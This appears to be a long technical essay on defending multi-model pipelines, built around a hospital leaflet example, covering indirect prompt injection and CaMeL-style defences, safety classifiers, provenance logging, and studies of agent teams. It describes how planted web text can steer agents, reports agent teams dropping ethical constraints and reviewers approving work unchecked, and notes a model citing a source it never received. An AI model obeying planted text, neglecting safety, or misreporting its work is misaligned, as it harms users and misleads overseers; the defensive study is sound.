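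Totals over many runs are more reliable than single attributions. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their search methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures in one system, although they usually named the wrong step in individual runs. A builder could therefore use these totals to decide which stage to retrain, then compare the old and new versions on the same fresh inputs.

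## Keeping injected content away from the planner

A check may give less protection against an outsider who plants text in a web page than against a drafter that accidentally writes 21 instead of 12, because the outsider is trying to get past it. Let s(x) be the chance that a faulty text x passes every check in the chain. For accidental errors, the share that gets through is the average of s(x) over the errors the stages make. An outsider who can try many wordings needs only one that works, so the relevant figure is closer to the maximum of s(x). A check that catches 95 percent of a drafter's errors may do little against a text chosen from the 5 percent it misses.

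A model may also treat planted text as an instruction, which can't happen with a wrong figure. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives the hospital's instructions and the web page as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix inside the model, and advises builders to rely more on ordinary code that limits what the system can do.

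### One model plans and another reads

The post cites CaMeL as one of the first major designs of this kind. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that can act but never sees untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but can't act. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how the parts fit together. Each part has limited access, so it can cause only certain kinds of fault.

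| Part | What it sees | What it can do | Faults it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | The user's request and descriptions of the tools | Write a program that lists the steps | A wrong or missing step |
| Reading model | Untrusted documents | Return values in a set format | A wrong or planted value |
| Interpreter (ordinary code) | The program and all stored values | Run the steps, call tools and label values | A wrong label |
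| Rules (ordinary code) | A requested tool call, its inputs and their labels | Allow or deny the call | Permission for a harmful call, or refusal of a harmless one |

The hospital's leaflet would go through CaMeL like this:

1. A member of staff asks for a leaflet that takes the drug's effect from the trial report and the storage advice from the web page, and wants it sent to a pharmacist for approval. The planning model sees only this request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program that fetches both documents, extracts the two pieces of information, has them written up and restyled, and submits the result.
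2. The interpreter fetches the documents and stores each one with two labels, which record where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. The reading model gets the trial report and returns the size of the reduction, the certainty of the wording and the age group. It then gets the web page and returns the storage advice. If the planted advertisement influences it, the advice to stop the other medicine may end up in the storage field, but the program doesn't gain a step.
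4. The drafter and stylizer also handle untrusted text, so they too run without tools. The interpreter labels their output according to everything that went into it.
5. Before the interpreter submits the leaflet, a rule examines the call and its labels. The hospital might allow submission only to its own pharmacists, for example.

The hospital's original planner decided on the steps and chose the points to include. CaMeL protects only the decision about steps. Choosing the points requires reading the documents, so that job moves to the reading model, where planted text can still influence the choice.

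The labels also need some care. Nikolaou and colleagues use a simple version with four levels, ordered from the user's point of view as trusted < user < untrusted < reading-model output. A value y calculated from x₁, …, xₙ gets the least trusted level among its inputs:

level(y) = max(level(x₁), …, level(xₙ)).

Under this scheme, the 12 percent that the reading model extracts from the trial report is no more trusted than the advertisement, so a rule that accepted only trusted text would block every leaflet. CaMeL's own labels record the actual sources, so a more useful rule could require the paragraph on the drug's effect to depend only on the trial report. But if the drafter writes the whole leaflet in one call, every paragraph depends on both documents, and the one on the drug's effect breaks the rule. The hospital would have to draft that paragraph in a separate call that never receives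 the web page.

### Several protected agents in a row

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protection survives when agents that each run CaMeL pass work to one another. It doesn't always, because one agent's message becomes the next agent's request, and CaMeL treats requests as trusted. If the first agent's message includes untrusted text it has read, the second agent's planning model receives that text as a trusted instruction.

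Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any such system with at least two agents and one tool whose output is untrusted. They assume that a user can ask any agent to read with one tool and pass the result to another. The proof shows that at least one request leaves the plan exposed, but not that every request does.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately, much as programmers do with database queries. The interpreter allows no tool output in the instruction. The data travels as labelled variables, and the next planning model never receives their contents. Multi-CaMeL would not have stopped the false notice that Xie and colleagues planted directly in a first model's instructions, because it still treats the original request as trusted.

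Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect by adapting AgentDojo, a test that has 97 harmless tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, and planted instructions that serve 35 attacker goals. They divided the tools among specialised agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
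|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from protecting each agent separately. Multi-CaMeL stopped about nine more attacks in total, so the argument about trusted messages supports it better than these numbers do. Flash Lite's low rate without protection is probably due to limited ability rather than resistance. It completed only 27.8 percent of the harmless tasks, and a model that struggles to follow its user's instructions will often fail to follow an attacker's too.

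The hospital's chain doesn't need multi-CaMeL if its drafter and stylizer have no tools and make no plans. Planted text could still change what they write, but it couldn't make them do anything else.

### What the protection costs

With CaMeL, agents complete fewer harmless tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a test in industrial equipment management, putting CaMeL in every agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

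Most of these failures arose because the planning model writes the whole program before any data is read. An ordinary agent that finds the trial report missing can look in another folder, but a CaMeL program does so only if the planning model planned for that problem. The planning model also needs the format of every tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added these formats to the tool descriptions.

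They ran all of this without any rules on tool calls, and such rules can also block harmless work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its rules on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. In 17 others, both CaMeL and their own extension of it blocked the plan.

Other measurements of CaMeL on AgentDojo vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a short paper from a security company, gives a completion rate of 67 percent. *Kairos* (2026) reports 40.4 percent for GPT-4.1 with the rules on, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues had measured 75.3 percent for the same model without protection. The two figures use different averages, but that can't explain so large a gap. These later results don't support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL's task performance is comparable to that of an unprotected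 system.

Some later designs give up part of the guarantee to complete more tasks. Progent lets the model choose each step after seeing the last result, but uses code to restrict its tool calls. In the *Kairos* comparison on GPT-4.1, Progent completed 82.1 percent of harmless tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but 5.4 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.4 percent for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which also keeps the step-by-step loop, reports completing 59 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL. When the tasks contained attacks, SecureClaw completed 356 of 629 and CaMeL completed 195. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. SecureClaw completed as many harmless tasks as Progent and let through 20 fewer attacks. Both comparisons come from developers of rival designs, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, so CaMeL might do better if its own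 developers ran the tests.

Designs also differ in how they track untrusted information. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Fides, which labels values for secrecy and trustworthiness; Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the inputs to sensitive tool calls; and NeuroTaint, which tries to follow influence through the model itself as well as the surrounding code. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that replacing data with labelled variables gives a deterministic guarantee, whereas some other systems ask a model to judge where information has flowed. That model has to read the untrusted text, which exposes it to injected instructions. CaMeL's labels can also be wrong, because its interpreter misses some indirect dependencies and can leave an untrusted value marked as trusted.

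Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL also doubles the number of model calls, though a chain that already uses three models would probably need fewer extra calls. Many of these systems ask a person to decide whether to allow an action that breaks a rule. People who get too many requests tend to approve them without reading them, so Tallam and Miller suggest reserving the strictest approval for actions that are external or hard to undo.

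For the hospital, the loss of flexibility matters less than these scores suggest. Every leaflet goes through the same steps, so a programmer could write the program once and have a colleague review it. The chain would then need no planning model, and most of the failures that come from planning too early would disappear. An assistant that has to handle any request its users make can't avoid them this way.

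### Relying on the model to resist

Builders can instead choose a model trained to ignore planted instructions, and add filters around it. The 2026 figures for this approach are good, but they measure different things.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% | Average success of instructions hidden in content that an agent processes |
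| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Success after 15 attempts, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | 0% | 129 test scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, without safeguards | 31.5% | Single attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, with safeguards | 0.5% | Single attempts |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from OpenAI's August 2026 tests, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Sol failed on only about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules. The hospital faces indirect attacks, which succeeded far more often. Anthropic's Opus 5 results, from July, appear in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's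 most robust model so far on the external test of indirect attacks.

A zero in 129 scenarios is encouraging, but a true rate of 2 percent would produce the same result about one time in fourteen. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* compares the Opus 4.8 figures that Anthropic published in May, and they also show how much the rate can depend on the safeguards around a model. A builder who uses the same model in a chain without those safeguards can't assume the lower rate.

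Tests with outside attackers had similar results. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a public competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which each model complied 0.5 to 8.5 percent of the time. It also cites a benchmark in which attacks on six leading models succeeded 13 to 43 percent of the time.

An average rate of 2 percent is also hard to translate into a risk for the hospital. It could mean that every planted text works on one reading in fifty, or that one text in fifty works nearly every time. In the second case, a single successful page could affect every leaflet that draws on it. The two cases have the same average s(x) but different maximums, a distinction made earlier, and published rates give only the average.

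Still, the strongest models weaken the practical case for CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without CaMeL, so adding it gave no extra protection there and lowered the model's task success. The researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might have succeeded. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

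How much a builder should rely on resistance therefore depends on what a successful attack could do. David C recommends giving a model that processes someone's text no more privileges than that person has, a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The hospital wouldn't let the owner of an unknown web page send messages to its patients, so a model that reads the page shouldn't be able to message them either. This restriction hardly limits the leaflet chain, because reading and writing don't require such access.

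### A safe plan and a false leaflet

Planted text can introduce a falsehood without giving the model an instruction. Suppose the web page falsely states that a later trial found a 40 percent reduction in readmissions. A reading model that extracts this figure is working correctly. The program runs as planned and every tool call is permitted, but the leaflet states something untrue to patients. Nearly all the attack rates above measure how often attackers get a system to take an action they want, such as sending a message or moving money, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

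The advertisement exposes the same gap, since its instruction is meant for patients. CaMeL can keep the chain from obeying the instruction but still let it reach them, because, as Tallam and Miller point out, it doesn't inspect the final output. They recommend a separate check for instructions that reach a human reader. A check on conduct could also reject the advice, even if the web page counted as a legitimate source.

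The hospital can limit what the web page contributes. If the reading model may return only a storage temperature, it can't pass on advice about another medicine. Restricting the format doesn't keep out a false number, because a field for percentages accepts 40 as well as 12. A rule that the paragraph on effectiveness must depend only on the trial report would exclude the 40. It wouldn't catch a drafter that changes 12 to 21, because both versions of the paragraph would have the same label.

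Wrong data can also get through without an attacker. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The coordinating program, written before the answer arrived, sometimes continued as if the data matched the request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "unchecked scope substitution". In the leaflet chain, a reading model asked about adults under 65 might return a result for all adults, correctly labelled as coming from the trial report. The program could catch this by requiring the reading model to return the age group with the figure and comparing that group with the one requested.

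So the leaflet still needs a factual check against the trial report. CaMeL's labels make that check easier to set up by separating the documents that count as evidence from the others the chain read. A program could use the labels to leave the web page out of the source text, so the check would no longer treat the advertisement as supported. If the check needs a model, that model should run without tools, because the leaflet may contain planted text.

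Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, can make sure that nobody leaves the check out. Before anything runs, it converts the planning model's program into a map of every possible path and tests rules about the order of steps. The hospital's rule could be

AG(submit ⇒ fact_check_called),

which means that on every path, at every point where the program submits a leaflet, the fact check has already run. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planning model so that it can repair the program. In a test based on computer security work, it caught all seven of the unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues had written, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so this demonstrates what such rules can cover and says little about how often real plans break them. The rule also guarantees only that the check runs before submission.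 The program must separately stop the leaflet if the check finds 21 where the trial report has 12.

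## Checking values at one stage or across the whole exchange

A leaflet can pass its fact check and still lead patients to stop a medicine they need. Suppose the planted advertisement is gone, but the trial report mentions that participants stopped an older medicine a week before starting the new drug. The planner lists this under "Getting ready for your new medicine", a sensible place for it. The drafter accurately describes what the trial participants did, and the stylizer makes the sentence shorter and friendlier.

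Every sentence is true and none gives an order, but many patients will read the paragraph as an instruction to stop the older medicine, and do so without asking a doctor, which the hospital's rule is meant to prevent. Comparing each stage's output with its input would not reveal the problem, because each stage worked as intended. The harm comes from combining the heading with the sentence and giving both to patients rather than to a pharmacist, who could read the same page safely.

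### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that checking components one at a time can't guarantee a safe system. Let cl(A) be everything a system can reach from a set of capabilities A. Suppose that u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden result f, but neither does so alone. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

In the leaflet, u₁ is the heading, u₂ is the sentence about the trial, and f is the implied advice. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. The proof doesn't show how often safe parts combine into something unsafe. In 42.6 percent of 900 recorded tool-using runs, some step needed several earlier results at once, but most such steps are presumably harmless.

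*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measured the problem for private information. Each model held one table of harmless facts, such as names or purchases, but their combined answers could reveal something private, such as a health condition. When each model decided alone whether to answer, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked 31 to 39 percent of the sensitive questions. When the models shared their records of earlier questions and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86 to 90 percent.

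The shared record had little effect on how many harmless tasks the models completed. Models using it completed 66 to 70 percent, compared with 64 to 76 percent for models deciding alone. Telling each model to guess the questioner's purpose slightly increased the number of sensitive questions blocked, but completion of harmless tasks fell to 53 to 62 percent.

### From two filters to one

Anthropic had a similar problem when it built filters to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used two classifiers, models trained to sort text into allowed and forbidden. One read the user's request, and the other read the reply without the request. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation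 Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but increased computation by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Further testing showed that some harmful replies look harmless to a reader who hasn't seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two filters with one "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request while the model is still writing. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the separate filters. That is less than half the rate, but at the old rate they would have found only about four, so the difference could easily be luck.

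The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it. If the cheap screen costs c₁ per exchange, the stronger classifier costs c₂, and the screen passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

In the two-stage system, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and e was about 10 percent, so the average was about 0.43 × c₂. Many false alarms are acceptable at the screen because it only passes cases on and never refuses anything. But the screen has to be sensitive, because the cases it misses never reach the stronger classifier.

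In the final version, the screen is a probe that reads Claude's internal activity and uses almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
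| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87 percent, from the 0.38 percent published in 2025 to 0.05 percent in the final system. Compared with the separate filters in the table, the drop is about a third. The largest improvement came with the exchange classifier, which suggests that reading the request and reply together also prevents false alarms. Some of the cost saving came from newer models rather than from the screen. The final system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Testers found one serious weakness in the system in 198,000 attempts.

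A hospital could copy this design, but it could use a probe only if it ran models whose internal activity it could read. Its screen would also send far more than 5.5 percent of texts to the stronger check, because every leaflet concerns a medicine, whereas few chatbot conversations concern weapons. If the screen costs a third as much as the stronger check, the arrangement saves money only when fewer than two thirds of the leaflets are sent on. Since thousands of patients may read one leaflet, running the stronger check on every leaflet is probably worth the cost.

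### Judging the reply instead of the request

OpenAI changed how it trains the model that writes the reply. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes too much depend on the user's apparent intent. The intent behind a question about biology or computer security is often unclear, and a general answer may be safe where a detailed one would not be. Their method, safe completion, rewards the model for its reply:

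r = h × s,

where h is the reply's helpfulness and s is how well it follows the safety rules, both from 0 to 1. A detailed reply with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 earns 0.45, while a more general one with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. A severe violation earns nothing, however helpful it is.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87 percent for the model trained to refuse. The main gain was in helpfulness, with reviewers finding the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30 percent.

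GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, also scored 90 percent on safety, compared with 85 percent for the older o3, though the two models differ in many other ways. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

In OpenAI's method, both scoring models read the request as well as the reply, and the model being trained should still refuse if the user states a harmful purpose. This makes the method closer to Anthropic's exchange classifier than the contrast between "input" and "output" suggests. The two methods can also work together, since OpenAI's trains the model that writes the reply and Anthropic's adds a separate check.

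*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones. In difficult test cases spread over several conversations, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. These figures are relative to the previous version, so they don't show how often the model still fails. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so a chain that passes on similar notes would need to check them as well.

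OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes several layers of protection against misuse in cyberattacks, including trained refusals, separate classifiers and context from other conversations. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

### The same advice for different readers

Even the full request may not reveal enough about the reader. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a model rate the safety of health and financial advice from three leading chatbots. The model rated the advice about 5 out of 7 ("safe") when it had no information about the user, but rated the same advice about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it also received the profile of a highly vulnerable user. Including as many as five personal details in the question, so that the chatbot could adapt its answer, did not fully close the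 gap.

This was an exploratory study, and Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against a large set of expert ratings. Describing someone as vulnerable may itself make a judge more cautious. But the drop appeared for all three chatbots and both subjects, so its direction is credible. A printed leaflet can't adapt to its reader, so the hospital's check should consider several kinds of patient, including someone who takes the older medicine and has nobody to ask about it.

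### Well-behaved models in a badly behaved group

Using a well-behaved model at every stage may not remove the need for these checks. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single models with groups of copies of the same model on twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical conduct. Groups of Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, their proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale than those of a single copy, or 2.27 points lower with refusals excluded.

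In the groups' records, when a manager divided up the work, ethical constraints that it hadn't written into a subtask tended to disappear. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking further. These failures may explain the gap. But it nearly closed with Claude Opus 4.5 in two of three settings, and Shen and colleagues found no general gap in the GPT models they tested.

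In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) again found large gaps between teams and single copies in newer Claude models. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a budget too small to treat nearly all of them. Software from teams of Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software from a single copy. For the more capable Mythos Preview, the gap was 59 points. But on a task about recommending news, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A builder therefore can't predict a group's conduct from the model's strength or from its results on another task.

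Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. They still reviewed one part at a time. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and appoint a "safety lead", one member who was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it.

Teams were less likely than single models to test the assembled software, notice harm and try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between them on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. The model that recorded these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have inflated the figure.

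*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that research of this kind doesn't establish that the individual models were perfectly aligned beforehand, so these studies don't prove that perfectly behaved models would form a badly behaved group. The tasks also forced a conflict between goals, so a hospital can't use the gaps to estimate how often an ordinary leaflet will go wrong. The gaps are still good evidence that somebody needs to test the finished product.

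### A stylizer that behaves differently after tuning

Tuning a stylizer can make it less safe as well as less accurate. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on 1,000 harmless examples in a particular style, such as lists or poems. The model became more likely to comply with harmful requests in that style. Adding a little safety training in the same style prevented most or all of the damage in the three models they tested.

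Role-play training had a similar effect in *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), where the average safety score of 95 models fell from 98.46 to 74.78. Instructions can also change a model's behavior without further training. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona initially complied with more harmful requests than ordinary models did, but also refused more of the harmless ones.

These experiments tested how models answer harmful requests, so they don't show that a stylizer trained for warmth would add dangerous advice to a leaflet. But they mean that a provider's safety results for the original model may not apply to the tuned one. The hospital should repeat its own tests after tuning, using texts in the style of its leaflets.

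### What a late check has to receive

In the hospital's chain, the stage with the most information about the task never sees the finished words.

| Stage | Purpose and intended readers | Trial report | Finished words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes, from the original request | Yes | No |
| Drafter | Only if the plan includes them | Only if the builder supplies it | No |
| Stylizer | Only if its instructions include them | No | Yes |
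| Final check | Only if the builder supplies them | Only if the builder supplies it | Yes |

An exchange classifier attached only to the stylizer would receive an instruction to be clear and warm, a draft, and a friendlier version of that draft. These might not show that the readers are patients. In a chain, the whole exchange runs from the original request to the finished leaflet, so the check needs both, along with the hospital's rules and a description of the intended readers. It should cover the complete leaflet, because a paragraph would look harmless without its heading.

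The trial report is useful here too, since it may reveal that doctors supervised the participants when they stopped the older medicine.

An earlier check on the plan is still worthwhile for catching plainly forbidden advice, such as the planted advertisement. But if it rejected every mention of stopping a medicine, it would also block plans that could lead to a safe leaflet. The late check can more usefully predict what a patient who takes the older medicine would do after reading the page. If the patient would probably stop taking it, the leaflet needs a sentence telling patients to speak to their doctor first, and some stage needs permission to add it.

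## What to log at each handoff

A late check on the leaflet requires the original request and the trial report, and finding the origin stage requires every text in between. These are available only if the chain saved them when it ran, so the hospital should keep a provenance record, a log of the inputs, model and instructions that produced each piece of text. A general vocabulary for such records has existed since 2013, and a team led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has extended it to language models.

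### Things, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, adopted its provenance model in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) builds the model from entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a printed book. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

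An entity has fixed aspects, so each version of a text can be its own entity. The plan, the draft and the leaflet are three entities, and each stage's work is an activity.

| PROV relation | What it links | Example from the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity and an entity it reads | Drafting used the plan |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity and the activity that made it | Drafting made the draft |
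| wasInformedBy | Two activities, one of which used what the other made | Restyling used what drafting made |
| wasDerivedFrom | Two entities | The draft's sentence on readmissions comes from the plan's |
| wasAssociatedWith | An activity and an agent | The drafter model did the drafting |
| wasAttributedTo | An entity and an agent | The draft is the drafter model's work |
| actedOnBehalfOf | Two agents | The drafter model worked for the hospital |

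Derivation is the most important relation for tracing a falsehood and the hardest to log. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, a log showing that the hospital's planner read the trial report and the web page before writing the plan doesn't show which document a given line came from. PROV doesn't specify how to establish a derivation.

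### What PROV-AGENT adds

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) represents each call to a model as an activity. The call uses a prompt and a description of the model that gives its name, provider and settings. It generates a response, which the record attributes to an AI agent, a new subtype of PROV's agent. The same graph includes ordinary data and calculations, so users can trace a model's decision back to the measurements behind it. Programmers add a short marker to each function and wrap the model in a recording component, and the software saves the prompts and responses automatically.

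The demonstration concerns a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model scores options for the upcoming layers, and GPT-4o picks one. Each decision affects the next, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. Souza and colleagues describe five queries that the graph supports, and all five also apply to the leaflet.

| Query about the printer | The same query about the leaflet |
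|---|---|
| What lies behind a decision, back to the first input? | Which texts led to this leaflet? |
| What did the agent decide at layer 2, from which options, and with what reasoning? | What did the planner select, from which documents, and what reason did it give? |
| What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision? | What did the drafter receive and return when it wrote 21? |
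| How did a decision influence later steps? | Which later texts used this plan? |
| Where did wrong data originate, and how did it spread? | Where did 21 percent come from, and which leaflets repeat it? |

Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They ran it on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live link from the sensors to the simulation was still under development, and they report no measurements of accuracy or cost. The queries follow recorded links, so they should work if the links are complete. But somebody has to notice a faulty decision before running the last query, and then has to find the faulty step in the path it returns.

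### A record for the leaflet

The graph links whole texts, but the hospital needs to follow single claims. The table shows what the hospital could record at each stage for the claim about readmissions. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing a single character of the text produces a different code. The codes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

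| Field | Planner | Drafter | Stylizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim identifier | C1 | C1 | C1 |
| Source passage | Trial report, page 4, sentence 2 | Same reference, copied from the plan | Same reference, copied from the draft |
| Model and version | Model A, version 3.1 | Model B, version 2.0 | Model C, version 1.4 |
| Instructions | "List what patients need to know", version 3 | "Write out the plan", version 5 | "Make it clear and warm", version 2 |
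| Input fingerprints | Trial report 3f1c, web page 88d2 | Plan a907 | Draft 5e41 |
| Output fingerprint | Plan a907 | Draft 5e41 | Leaflet c26b |
| Wording of the claim | "may cut readmissions by roughly 12 percent in adults under 65" | "may cut readmissions by roughly 21 percent in adults under 65" | "cuts readmissions by roughly 21 percent" |
| Changes made | None | 12 became 21 | Removed "may" and "in adults under 65" |
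| Checks and results | Wording matches the source passage: passed | Draft states the size of the trial: failed | Reading level: passed |
| Exception approved by | None | Hospital pharmacist, for draft 5e41: may omit the size of the trial | None |

An investigator tracing the 21 percent figure starts with leaflet c26b and works back. The stylizer's input, draft 5e41, already contains 21, but the drafter's input, plan a907, has 12. The drafter received nothing else, so it introduced the figure. If the drafter had also received a web page containing the number 21, the investigator couldn't tell from the record whether the drafter made a slip or took the figure from the wrong document.

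The word "may" is in draft 5e41 but not in leaflet c26b, so the stylizer removed it. The instructions field shows that the stylizer was using version 2 of "Make it clear and warm". If the hospital keeps a history of its instructions, it can look up who wrote that version.

The record doesn't show why the drafter wrote 21. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of evidence tracing, says that no log, however detailed, can show that a particular input changed an output. Showing that requires rerunning the step with the input changed or removed. The survey therefore advises builders to log each step in ordinary detail and spend the rest of their budget on the ability to rerun steps and on people who can judge whether evidence supports a claim. To rerun a step, the hospital would need the exact model version and settings as well as the stored texts.

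### Events, evidence and a stage's own account

All three columns cite the same sentence of the trial report, but that sentence supports only the planner's version of the claim. The citation stayed through both changes because each stage copied it along with the text. A complete log of events can still miss this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that a trace records what each step did but "not what it relied on".

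*From Agent Traces to Trust* therefore separates two views of a run. The process view shows what happened and in what order. The support view links each claim to the evidence that supports or contradicts it. Neither can replace the other, because different runs can produce the same support view, and a text can influence a claim without justifying it. For example, the drafter's figure of 21 percent came from a sentence in the plan that gives the figure as 12 percent, and so contradicts the claim. To add the support view to the leaflet's record, the hospital needs one more field, which records whether the cited passage supports the claim as now worded.

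The fields also differ in reliability. The survey distinguishes links that the software records as it runs, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that an agent declares about itself, which are the weakest. In the leaflet's record, the software can record the model version, the instructions and the fingerprints. A person or model infers the verdict on support. A source reference from the planner is only declared until someone checks it.

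Suppose the hospital asks the drafter why it wrote 21, and the drafter answers that it took the figure from the trial report, but the input fingerprints show that it never received the report. Its explanation is text generated after the event, and a model can cite a passage it didn't use. Reasoning written before the answer has the same weakness, because it is also generated text and not a measurement of how the model arrived at the answer. Both the explanation and the reasoning can suggest what to test in a rerun.

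Models that read logs often fail to notice when the evidence is only an agent's own account. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models the records of coding agents' runs. The models correctly named the fault the agent was working on in 74 to 91 percent of runs. But only 41 to 69 percent of the passages they cited as evidence rested on anything other than the agent's own words, and each model overestimated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. So a log should label a stage's own account as such.

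### What current systems and formats record

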